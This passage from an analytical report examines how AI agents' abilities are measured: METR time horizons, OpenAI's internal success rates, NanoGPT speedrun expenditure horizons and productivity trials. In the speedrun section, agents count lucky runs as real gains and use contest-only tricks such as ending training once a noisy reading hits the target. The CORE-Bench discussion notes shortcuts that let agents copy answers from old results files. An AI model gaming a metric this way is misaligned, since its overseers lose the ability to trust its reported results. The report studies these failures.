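METR has practical reasons for not measuring horizons above 80% reliability. On the example curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. To measure that directly, METR would need a great many tasks of about half a minute, with reliable human times for each, and one faulty task in every hundred would be enough to hide the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike.

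That expectation is reasonable but untested, and it may not hold. As the previous section noted, an agent that always fails at a few kinds of task can double its 50% horizon while its 99% horizon hardly changes. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know its 99% horizon, but the 50% horizon may be enough for someone who can check the result in a few minutes and throw away the failures.

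### Tidy tasks

The most damaging criticism is that the tasks leave out features of real work. Witkin, Marcus and Lee all make it in some form, and METR agrees with much of it. METR listed ways its tasks differ from real ones in the original paper, and Witkin built part of his case on that list. A program must be able to score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be and how much sensible judgement they need. No task involves working with or competing against others. Few require the agent to be careful with a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake.

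These conditions matter even for the login fault. As a METR task, it would come with a complete description and a test of whether the repair works. At the company, the engineer might have to ask the customer what happened, check whether a colleague is rewriting the same page, and avoid locking out thousands of users while she tests a fix. An agent could pass every test and still produce a repair that her colleagues would reject.

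METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and a follow-up found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The restriction to software is a related weakness. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam's comparison with company data suggests that time horizons can be far lower even within AI development, with 80% success on real research tasks at about 9 minutes in Google and 16 in OpenAI.

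Witkin went further and wrote that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many workers. He is right that a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks can't settle that question, but he goes too far in finding it hard to say what of substance the benchmark shows. In 2023 the best model usually failed at self-contained programming tasks that take a person ten minutes, and three years later the best model usually completed ones that take several hours. That is a real gain in ability, even if it doesn't tell us how much the models are worth to an employer. It also shows that agents have become better at staying on course through a long task, at least when the goal is clear and they can test their work. Sceptics in early 2025 thought agents had not improved at this.

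### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published a report responding to both the shortage of hard tasks and the complaint about tidy ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on work relevant to AI research and development. They argue that the models' capabilities in this area are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure".

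METR has extended its time-horizon chart with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The earlier chart had shown horizons doubling about every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially. The old tasks could no longer show whether the trend had slowed after Mythos Preview, so continued growth on harder tasks is important evidence.

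However, human completion times are harder to measure for longer tasks. If four engineers each spend 40 hours on a task, METR has to pay for a month of full-time work to get one point on its chart, and some of the engineers may fail. METR will have to rely more on estimates as tasks get longer, and if the errors in those estimates grow with task length, they will distort the doubling time.

#### Tasks that need judgement

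METR also gave models work that no program can score. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers, who design such evaluations professionally, considered none of them useful.

Designing a useful evaluation is hard in ways that coding tests rarely measure. Suppose a model proposes to test whether agents can find security flaws and writes a hundred small programs with one flaw in each. The programs can run perfectly and the grading can be correct, but the test is still useless if every leading model already finds all the flaws, or if agents can spot them by searching for one suspicious command. The designer has to foresee these problems and choose a better question, because no error message will reveal them.

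In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Arguments have no answer key, so a reader has to notice flaws such as a word that changes its meaning halfway through or a conclusion that needs a premise the writer never defends. An agent needs a similar skill to check whether the evidence in its own research report supports the conclusion.

Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier their predecessors were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful. The most likely explanation is that the bar is a minimum standard, which a design can meet without being worth running. If so, models have gone from poor designs to passable ones in a year.

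Two ratings a year apart can't provide a doubling time, so they can't settle the main dispute, which is how fast judgement is improving. Judgement may be improving as fast as programming from a lower starting point. If a model's horizon were 15 minutes on tasks that need judgement and 16 hours on tidy code, the gap would be six doublings. At four months per doubling, judgement would be two years behind programming and would keep improving at the same rate. Or judgement may be improving more slowly, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. In that case, the gap would widen.

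METR can't decide between these possibilities by collecting more scores from well-specified tests. Even its report on Anthropic earlier that month used such tests to measure the pace of progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the report as finding progress at roughly twice its earlier pace. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tasks and said he wasn't surprised by the models' shortcomings on open-ended work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to read every answer, can read only so many, and may disagree.

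## How well do agents do the real work of AI research?

By October 2026, agents were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research jobs that OpenAI's staff gave them, up from less than a quarter in March. They still failed at most of the longer jobs, and people still came up with almost all the important ideas. The jobs were work that somebody at the company wanted done, so the complaint that METR's tasks are too tidy doesn't apply to them. But nobody fixed the list of jobs in advance, the human working times are estimates, and OpenAI sells the agents it is judging.

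### How OpenAI judges the work

A benchmark designer writes a task and a test for it before any agent sees them. In a company, by contrast, the assessment comes after the work. For example, a researcher asks an agent why a training run has slowed down, the agent investigates, and people ask only later how long the job would have taken a person or whether the answer was right.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) explains how the company did this for jobs from January to July. It used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines past sessions. OpenAI grouped the jobs by how long they would probably have taken a person, and counted only those whose outcome it could establish. It also dropped chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose across the groups.

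Leaving out the unclear cases could change the success rate a lot. If an agent does 100 jobs, 30 have unclear outcomes, and it succeeds at 46% of the other 70, it has about 32 known successes. Its true success rate could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The published rate would be too high if the unclear outcomes are mostly failures, such as a vague analysis that nobody used.

The estimated times may be wrong too. METR recently asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate from the code how many hours programmers had spent on six contributions to a project. Its total was 37% below what the programmers remembered. It guessed about 7 hours for one small patch whose writer reported 40, because most of the work had been reading and experiments that left no trace in the code. If OpenAI's classifier erred by as much, its two-to-four-hour jobs would take people between three and six hours, and the agents would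 be better than the labels imply. But OpenAI's classifier may have more information than the code alone, so it could underestimate by less or overestimate the times instead.

In the September figures, a job could also count as a success if a person had helped the agent. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs. If agents succeeded at 40 out of 100 such jobs, they did fewer than 20 without help.

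In the same report, OpenAI announced it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition sets no success rate, so a system that finishes a three-day task only occasionally would still meet it.

### What changed between March and October

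The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* appeared on 18 November. Its headline figures are for jobs that agents complete on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour jobs than they did in March on jobs half as long. This comparison doesn't rely on a fitted curve, and it suggests that agents improved substantially in seven months.

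Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la ...* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could account for some of the improvement. The effect could be large because success rates vary so much between kinds of work. OpenAI gives rates for three kinds, and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds two more.

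| Kind of job | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

If a team gives its agents only two of these jobs, monitoring runs and writing code for the systems that run finished models, their overall success rate depends on the mix. When monitoring makes up 10% of the work, the agents succeed 30% of the time. When it makes up 40%, they succeed 47% of the time. That shift in the mix raises the success rate by more than half, even though the agents haven't improved at either job.

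Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. If they give an agent harder faults after watching it fix simple ones, its success rate can fall even as it becomes more useful. OpenAI reported in September that its staff had been handing over longer and more high-level work over the year. The table separates jobs by length, so it would account for longer jobs but not for harder jobs of the same length. OpenAI could separate the change in jobs from the improvement in agents by giving the model it used in March a sample of October's jobs. Until someone does that, the rise from 23% to 46% is a fair measure of how agents did on the work they were given, but it is less certain evidence of how much they improved.

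The differences between kinds of work don't quite fit the idea that agents do best where a computer can check the result. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Yet a program can test infrastructure far more easily than a message to colleagues. The most likely explanation is that writing has a looser standard, since a colleague can still use a summary with one clumsy paragraph, while software with one bad line may not run. Answering a question about a codebase probably also takes less time than building a new training environment.

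#### What the researchers think of it

OpenAI asked its researchers where the core ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working ideas out in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Infobae, one researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

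Staff complained that agents lack "research taste", a sense of which experiments are worth running, and that they produce sloppy work that someone has to review closely before using it at scale. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design evaluations. One pretraining researcher agreed that people are still better at choosing ideas, but had no confidence that this would last. Success rates hardly measure this skill, so an agent could score higher on four-hour jobs for years without getting better at deciding which ones to do. According to the September report, high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what agents wrote.

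The behaviour of OpenAI's staff is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a classifier. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions moved. This suggests that staff were getting help elsewhere, which fits the 72% success rate on technical questions.

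Usage is harder to interpret. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's list prices, twice what METR assumes a junior AI researcher earns in eight hours. By mid-October, more than two-thirds ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. But the researchers didn't pay for this usage themselves, and a company that makes models doesn't pay list price to use them. An agent that fails three times before it succeeds also costs more than one that succeeds the first time, so high spending can reflect failure as well as success.

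In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or in a separate question 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents for three months. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, and people often overstate what they would give up when they don't have to do it. Still, it would be odd for researchers to value the agents this highly if they were as unreliable as a 35% success rate suggests. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that failures set researchers back very little. A researcher who starts eight agents and throws away five of the results still has three useful ones.

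### The same figures can show rapid growth or almost none

METR's method for turning success rates into a time horizon can be applied roughly to OpenAI's table, but the result depends on which horizon is used.

In March, the success rate was 23% for jobs of two to four hours and 13% for jobs of four to eight hours. Those rates are odds of 0.30 (0.23/0.77) and 0.15 (0.13/0.87), so doubling the length of a job halved the odds. On a scale where each step is a doubling, the midpoints of the two groups are 2.8 hours, or √(2 × 4), and 5.7 hours, or √(4 × 8). If the same rule holds for shorter jobs, the chance of success is 50% (odds of 1) at about 50 minutes and 80% (odds of 4) at about 13 minutes.

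In October, the odds of success were 0.85 on 2.8-hour jobs and 0.54 on 5.7-hour jobs, so doubling the length cut the odds by only 37%. The line relating odds to job length was flatter because agents had improved more on the longer jobs than on the shorter ones. Extending that line to shorter jobs gives odds of 1 (a 50% chance) at 2.2 hours, but the odds then rise so slowly that they reach 4 (an 80% chance) only at about 16 minutes.

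| | March | October | Growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |

People can use the same four percentages to argue that progress is rapid, by quoting the first row, or to doubt it, by quoting the second.

The calculation is only an illustration, and the 80% horizons in the second row deserve much less trust than the 50% horizons in the first. The calculation included no jobs of under two hours, so the 80% horizons lie far outside the data. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the four-to-eight-hour jobs in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. At 37%, it would be under 10 minutes, which is absurd because it is shorter than in March even though the agents would have done better. Neither change would move the 50% horizon much.

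One can also assume that doubling the length of a job still halved the odds of success in October, as it did in March. A line with that slope comes within three percentage points of each October rate, and a change in delegation could easily cause a gap that small. The line gives a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours and an 80% horizon of 41 minutes, more than three times the March figure. Two success rates per month are too few to show whether the 80% horizon tripled or stayed the same.

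But the 80% horizon might really have stood still, because jobs that always fail can hold it down while the 50% horizon grows, as with the unfamiliar tasks in the earlier example. In a company, these jobs may include short ones where the request is unclear or the agent lacks permission to use a system it needs. OpenAI would then gain more from clearer requests and working permissions than from a more capable model.

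### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam bases his argument on the 80% horizon. He derived the horizons mentioned earlier, 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, from OpenAI's monthly success rates for jobs of different lengths and from a similar chart, covering only one period, that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He writes that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He also thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

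Naam's figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI matches the one in the calculation above only by coincidence. He raised OpenAI's own number to allow for unclear or unsolvable requests and for faults in agents' tools, while the calculation makes no such allowance.

Google's conclusions about its own research are at least consistent with a short horizon. The safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that agents were automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

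#### How large is the gap?

Multiplying Naam's figures shows that he is comparing against benchmark-based horizons of nearly 9 hours for OpenAI and just over 6 for Google. These come from a rule of thumb, not from tests of long tasks. Among the models METR had measured, five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index went with roughly a doubling of the 80% horizon, so people use a new model's index score to estimate its horizon. If we instead use the 4 hours on METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, the gap is 15 times for OpenAI and 27 times for Google. These ratios are probably too low, because the later models in his comparison may well have longer horizons than Mythos Preview, but by this comparison extrapolation more than doubles the gap for OpenAI.

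The two sides of the comparison may also be based on different kinds of workers. METR's times come from newcomers to the code, while OpenAI defines the time only as what "a human" would take. Naam notes that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster than a newcomer. If the companies' estimates describe their own researchers, and the full factor of ten applies, Naam's gaps shrink from 33 and 41 times to 3.3 and 4.1 times. With horizons doubling every four months, that is a lag of seven or eight months. If the estimates describe a competent outsider, the gaps need no correction.

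Unclear requests affect an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. If one short job in ten is impossible, an agent that completes 85% of the possible ones succeeds only 76.5% of the time, which is below the 80% threshold. If one in five is impossible, even a perfect agent only just reaches it. METR repairs or removes tasks like these, but they stay in a company's records. Naam tried to correct for this, so it shouldn't explain the whole gap, but small errors in the correction can change the result a lot. It also isn't clear that all of it should be corrected for, because a good colleague would ask what a muddled request means, and an agent that guesses wrong has failed at part of the job.

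Naam's central point holds despite these objections. An 80% horizon of several hours on METR's tasks does not mean that a researcher can give an agent several hours of her own work and expect it to succeed four times out of five. Even with the most generous correction for expertise, his figures show at least a threefold gap. The exact ratios are much less certain, because each divides an extrapolated horizon by an adjusted one.

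His claim that the gap is widening is weaker still. It rests on four months of data at 80% success, and the calculation above showed that two percentage points can turn growth into decline there. At 50% success, the same company's figures imply a doubling about every five months, close to the four months on METR's chart. If that is right, agents are improving at real research almost as fast as on the benchmark, but from a much lower level.

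### What an agent's research is worth in money

OpenAI and Google supplied, sorted and judged their own evidence. In July, METR (2026) proposed a way for outsiders to measure research ability in dollars. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

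METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that critics of *A Bear Case* had cited. Entrants must train a model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR (2026) had earlier pointed out that such contests let anyone compare agents' contributions with what people have achieved on the same problem.

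METR first had to estimate what it costs humans to cut training time by 1%. Two of the most prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8% of the training time, or about 14 hours for each 1%. An AI judge estimated 10 hours per 1% across all contributions, but it had underestimated the two contributors' hours, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 16. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

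Next, METR gave six models the code as it stood in March 2026. Each worked alone for up to five days and could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and on experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran the final versions of their code. Training times vary a little by chance, and the agents had counted lucky runs as improvements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300.

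At the human rate, spending $10,000 would produce a 4% improvement. Opus 4.8 spent its budget and achieved 1.5%. Running the agent again may not help much, because METR suspects that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and the first run would already have found most of them. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on experiments, many of them probably wasteful. But METR thinks a more efficient scaffold would probably have found the same speedup for less money, rather than a much larger one.

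The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected tricks such as ending the training as soon as a noisy measurement reached the target, which saves time in the contest but would be useless elsewhere. He described most of the other changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He admired one change, in which GPT-5.5 studied its own timing records, found that loading the data was slowing everything down, and rewrote that part. Human contestants changed the model's design in ways that other projects could reuse more often than the agents did.

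The dollar values depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% gain takes only $1,000 of human work, the horizon falls to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5, which reverses their order. If it takes $10,000, the horizons rise to $14,400 and $9,400. METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human effort. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 further hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR's figure leaves out. Counting those hours would make the agents look better. Whatever human work costs, two older models found no improvements and two newer ones found real but small ones, on code that people had already been speeding up for almost two years.

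The speedrun favours agents in one respect, because they can score an attempt within a couple of minutes, but this helps little when the remaining improvements need new ideas. One contributor told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not computing power, and both contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. This agrees with what OpenAI's staff said about research taste.

METR tested agents working alone, so its result doesn't cover researchers who use agents to try out their own ideas, as OpenAI's staff mostly do. The models it tested were also behind the frontier by the time the results came out. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become ...* reports that METR hadn't tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

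Prime Intellect has since run all three models on a related contest. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models in a version of the speedrun about optimizers, the methods that adjust a model during training. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap that Prime Intellect measures, compared with 53.6% for Opus 5 and 39.4% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's best run lasted almost nine days and Opus 4.8's lasted three, so comparing their final scores is a little unfair. But after 24 hours, Fable 5's result was already slightly better than Opus 4.8's final one. Prime Intellect's scores can't be converted into METR's dollars, and nobody has published a maintainer's verdict on whether the new solutions do more than adjust settings. The scores nevertheless make it unlikely that the small gains METR found in July are still the best that agents can manage on this kind of problem.

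## Do agents help people get more done in other workplaces?

Programmers probably now get more done with agents than without them, but much of the gain disappears between writing code and releasing a finished product. Outside software, the evidence is too limited for a general answer.

This question is about uplift, the change in what people get done when they have AI help. An agent's success rate alone doesn't determine its uplift, because briefing the agent and checking its work also take time. Suppose an agent succeeds at 46% of a programmer's one-hour jobs, and she does the rest herself after it fails. If briefing and checking take her 10 minutes per job, the average job takes 10 + 0.54 × 60, or about 42 minutes. If they take 40 minutes, the average rises to about 72 minutes. She saves time only if they take less than about 28 minutes.

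### Experienced programmers with the AI of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025 to measure how AI affected programmers' speed. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real jobs on open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. After they estimated how long each job would take with and without AI, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

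Jobs took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Their time estimates were otherwise fairly good, since the jobs they expected to be long generally were. People can evidently judge their work well and still be wrong about whether AI speeds it up, so surveys that ask them to estimate their own gains deserve little weight.

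Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down.

The slowdown doesn't contradict METR's estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, because that estimate is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the code. If fixing a login page would take a newcomer an hour but takes the engineer who wrote it 15 minutes, an agent that succeeds half the time saves her at most seven and a half minutes on average, minus the time she spends briefing it and checking its work. Becker and colleagues thought that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might well see large gains,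 and that better AI could speed up even the experts in their study.

### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The margins of error run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

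The bigger problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

Suppose a programmer has eight two-hour jobs on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two jobs like the ones he avoided, which take 20 hours each without AI and about two hours with it. Across all ten, AI would cut his time from 56 hours to about 18, or by 67%. If he submits only the eight ordinary jobs, the trial records a saving of 10%.

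The example exaggerates the bias if the programmer is wrong about the 20 hours, as people were in the first trial. He also might never have done a 20-hour job without AI. In that case, he gained a piece of work that wasn't worth 20 hours to him, rather than saving 18 hours. Other participants worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a job had taken.

METR thinks its estimates are likely too low, but considers them only very weak evidence of how much AI helps. In a progress report from the same period, it goes further and says the new data suggest "material acceleration". *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted in March 2026, estimated a speedup as high as 20% under assumptions chosen to lean high. But no reanalysis can recover data from the programmers who stayed out of the experiment, and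 they may have been the ones who gained most.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainer

The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which code it accepts, can reject a fix that passes a benchmark's tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes for problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

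Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem, and others broke code elsewhere. Many worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. In the login example, an agent might paste the same password check into four files. The site would then reject empty passwords, but whoever changed the rule next would have to find all four copies.

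OpenAI's audit had found tests that reject good fixes, so the benchmark errs in both directions. OpenAI points out that part of the cause is that people wrote these problem reports for colleagues they could talk to. METR's agents had one attempt and couldn't discuss the reports with anyone, and METR thinks better instructions would remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

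The share of fixes that maintainers would accept hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. But many fixes that would once have failed the tests now worked, and their only fault was being badly written, which leaves a colleague much less to repair. Flat benchmark scores may miss the same kind of gain.

### Rerunning other people's research

Agents did much better in a small trial with unfamiliar code. The trial grew out of CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce a published paper's result from its code and data. When scores approached 100%, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined what researchers could still learn from the benchmark.

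Fifteen of the 45 tasks turned out to have errors, and 20 had shortcuts. An agent could sometimes copy the answer from an old results file without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the next four each missed one task.

The agents with nearly tied scores still differed in practical ways. One cost about 60% less than another with the same score. Agents also judged their own work poorly. In repeated runs, five of them succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A person who relies on such an agent can't save time by checking only the answers it reports low confidence in.

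In the trial, five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They were each randomly assigned some papers to do by hand and others to do with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. Across 50 sessions, those done by hand took 2.11 times as long as those done with the agent. Five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the agent sessions did, so the true gain was probably larger. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent needed no help after the researcher started it.

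But the five researchers were also authors of the paper, and they knew when they had an agent. The team didn't set out to check that every final answer was right, so a quick wrong answer could count as time saved. These researchers were new to the code, unlike the programmers in METR's first trial, and their model was a year newer. Either difference could explain why AI halved the time in this trial but lengthened it in METR's.

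### A company that tried to double its output

Trials of single jobs can't show what happens when a whole company uses agents for months. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review and accepted.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 programmers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active programmer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, so the researchers compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been, at the level of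 use the company had reached by April.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that the count didn't double just because people split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The size of the effect is less certain, since other methods put the average gain after adoption between 14% and 42%, and the lowest estimates are not clearly different from zero. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% is statistically uncertain. This is broadly consistent with METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers down in large, mature projects.

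The company also chose a measure that leaves out most of the added spending and review work. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per programmer a month to $856 in nine months. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%.

At those shares, 39 of every 100 pull requests before the change would have gotten a comment and 61 wouldn't. Afterwards there would be 310 pull requests, of which about 65 got a comment and 245 didn't. People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number without a comment about quadrupled.

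He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company later reversed, which counts against a sudden fall in quality. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites less reassuring data from the software vendor Faros AI. Among 22,000 programmers, review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than individual output. Growth rates can mislead when the starting number is small, since going from one incident to two is a 100% rise. Human review also remains common in some places. Across 224 organizations with public AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) puts the review rate for changes without traceable AI use at a steady 80%, with a median gap of about eight points between those changes and AI-written ones.

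### How more code becomes only a few more releases

Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and can review 25. If agents double the number it writes to 40 but it can still review only 25, it finishes 25% more changes, and the review queue grows by 15 a week.

Changes also have to work together. Five changes to the same login page make 10 pairs that might conflict, and ten changes make 45. Somebody then has to decide whether the whole product is ready for customers.

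Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain remains after these stages. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and compared AI users with similarly active programmers a year earlier. People who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases.

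The economists explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. In a standard formula of this type, using the values they estimated and holding human effort constant, output at the next stage is

y = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where x is the output of the stage before and 1 means the level before AI. If x doubles, y rises by 43%. However large x becomes, y can't rise by more than 59%, because people still have to do their part. The formula can be applied repeatedly to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, starting from the measured rise in lines:

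| Stage | Measured gain | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | starting point |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The economists chose the two values to fit these same measurements, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. Lines of code are also a poor starting point, because AI often writes more of them than a job needs. And releases vary in how much work they contain. A company that updates its product every month will make 12 releases a year whether each contains three improvements or thirty.

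Demirer and colleagues tracked four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps increased in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Customers also have limited time for apps, which better programming won't change. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

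### Outside software

This evidence focuses heavily on programmers, partly because agent benchmarks also focus on programming. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, by Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, matched more than 10,000 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to the work Americans do on computers.

| Field | Matching benchmark tasks | US workers | Tasks per million workers |
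|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 8,622 | 5.2 million | 1,660 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | 175 |
| Management | 676 | 11 million | 61 |

Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of computer-based work activities. A language model matched the benchmarks to activities, so the shares are approximate, and a match shows only that some test involves the activity. Because of the gaps in coverage, a rising average across agent benchmarks is little evidence of whether agents are getting better at management, though the gaps don't show that agents are bad at it.

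The same benchmarks covered 85.4% of the broader skills that the team listed. If agents can apply a skill from one job to another, the activities missing from the benchmarks matter less, but sceptics in 2025 doubted that they can. Some work, such as a manager settling a dispute between two departments, also can't be checked by running a test suite.

Researchers have measured productivity gains from AI in customer support, writing and other office work. Demirer and colleagues note that most published estimates of AI's effect on productivity, across all fields, fall between 15% and 50%, but that most of these estimates are for autocomplete and chatbots. When a chatbot drafts a reply to a complaint, the employee still has to investigate the complaint, issue the refund and correct the account. We can therefore infer little from a chatbot's effect on productivity about the effect of an agent that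 attempts the whole job.

### Weak agents or slow adoption?

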